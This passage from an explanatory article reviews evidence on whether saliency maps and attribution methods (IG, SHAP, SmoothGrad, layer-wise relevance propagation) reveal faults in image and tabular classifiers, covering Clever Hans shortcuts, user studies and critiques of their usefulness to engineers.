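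The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that functions like $g$ may not be rare among trained models. The first is an average-case result for the simple functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is a normally distributed random number and $n$ is at least 2. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time.

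The second is a set of experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. Bilodeau and colleagues used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets.

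The image experiments are a harsh test because they changed one pixel at a time, and a single pixel rarely matters much. Heatmap users usually want to know about a region, such as a tag or a tumour. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't measure how often a trained network's heatmap would mislead a user about a whole region.

Despite the theorem, all the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also run the network on many altered images and observe how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this would take for ten pixels that might contain a watermark, assuming that the output never changes faster than the pixels do. About 20,000 runs would give a more than 90% chance of detecting a 1% effect from a 5% change, with no false alarms. The number of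 runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach can't search a whole photograph. But someone who already suspects a particular tag can remove it and run the network again.

### Faults that maps have revealed

The best-known success of saliency maps comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. Both were accurate on horses. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for one classifier, but for the other it highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. The researchers named such behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst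 found that Hans was responding to unintentional cues from his handler (*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*).

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the tag mattered with two tests. Cutting it out of horse pictures made the second classifier much less confident that they showed horses but hardly affected the first. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the second classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

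The faulty classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. It was not a neural network, although people often tell this story as one about neural networks. The neural network in the comparison relied on the horse.

The neural network had a fault of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through its maps by eye. They found it with a method called spectral relevance analysis, which works on a whole dataset:

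1. Make a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps together with a clustering algorithm.
4. Look for well-separated groups, which suggest that the classifier uses different strategies for different images.

For aeroplanes, one group of maps highlighted the borders of the image. The network accepted only square images, so software had padded the pictures to make them square, which gave most aeroplane pictures a plain blue border. The network had learned to use that border as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

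DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that neural networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays did well on images from the same sources as their training data, but much worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including text markers near the edges of the images. When the researchers swapped markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19, the predictions shifted. The poor results at other hospitals were already a sign of a problem, and the maps helped to suggest a cause.

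These successes are compatible with the poor results for unknown clues. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't know about the source tag in advance, but it was visible in one corner of many of the images they inspected. A map can make such a clue stand out because nobody expects a horse classifier to use the corner. The 2022 experiments with unknown clues involved images that didn't contain the clue, and in some experiments the clue was a blurred background, which would be hard to recognise as a clue in any map.

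The interventions also mean that the findings don't depend on whether the attribution method is sound. In each case, the map suggested what to change, and the changed prediction showed that the network relied on it. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation fail the randomisation tests, but the network would still classify the Ferrari with a tag as a horse if the map had been random.

### Do maps help people to judge a network?

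If a map explains how a network works, people who have seen it should be better at predicting what the network will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 people. They asked each participant whether a VGG16 network would recognise the cat or horse in 14 new photographs, and paid a bonus of £0.50 for each correct answer. For each photograph, participants first saw 12 similar examples. The network had found the object in six of these, missed it in three, and wrongly reported it in three. Half of the participants also saw relevance maps of the examples, and half saw the network's scores for each class, so some saw both and some saw neither.

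In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants with maps answered correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without ($p = 0.045$). The difference is less than one additional correct answer over 14 photographs. The maps did help people notice some of the features that affected the network. The researchers conclude that the field should look beyond explanations of single images.

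The choice of method may have limited the benefit, because the maps came from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that tends to lose information from a network's last layers, which distinguish a horse from a cat.

Any heatmap is also limited because it can't show which property of a highlighted area matters. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that analyse heart traces, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat. The network might be using the wave's height, shape or timing, and you would need to know which to predict its response to a new trace.

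In both of Adebayo's studies, people had to decide whether a network was fit for use. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a network's predictions and maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With IG maps, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty network's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected a network trained on mislabelled images more firmly, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on predictions because they could recognise dog breeds, and that they couldn't judge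 predictions this way in an unfamiliar field.

The 2022 study had 200 participants and included a control group that saw only predictions. The researchers warned some participants that the network might rely on a spurious signal, and told the others nothing. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a class. They also tested influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings for the faulty network:

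| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. SmoothGrad also had some effect in the right direction. Participants who saw its maps gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while those who saw only predictions and had no warning gave both a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so it is fair to say that the SmoothGrad participants did not reject the faulty network.

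### Are the maps useful to engineers?

Stephen Casper judges interpretability research by whether its tools help engineers find and fix faults. When he was a PhD student at MIT, he told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that the field was "not actively and reliably producing tools for this right now". He acknowledged some good examples but saw them as exceptions.

Filan argued for basic science because a better general understanding of neural networks could be valuable if we come to rely on them for important work. Casper agreed that such research can be useful, but he thought that too much of the field's effort was going into it, that powerful AI might arrive before the research became useful, and that benchmarks and practical applications give clearer signs of progress.

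Casper objects to saliency maps in particular because they only describe how a network handles individual images. An engineer might learn the same things by looking through test images for what the network's mistakes have in common. He and his colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on networks with Trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They measured the average difference between each map and a mask of the trigger. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but only one consistently beat a blank map.

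A good saliency map can easily have a larger error than a blank one. If the trigger covers 1% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.01. A map that scores the trigger correctly at 1 and every other pixel at 0.02 has an error of about 0.02, twice as large, even though a viewer would see the trigger immediately. Casper himself accepts that a map can be informative without matching the mask. But a blank map is easy to beat, because a map that highlighted only one pixel of the trigger would have a smaller error.

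The aeroplane borders are a better answer to his objection. Software added them after the photographs left the dataset, so an engineer looking through the original pictures would not have seen them. The network was also accurate on its test images, which had the same kind of borders, so its mistakes might not have revealed the problem either. But looking at individual maps hadn't revealed the problem, and finding it took a clustering algorithm and a whole dataset of maps.
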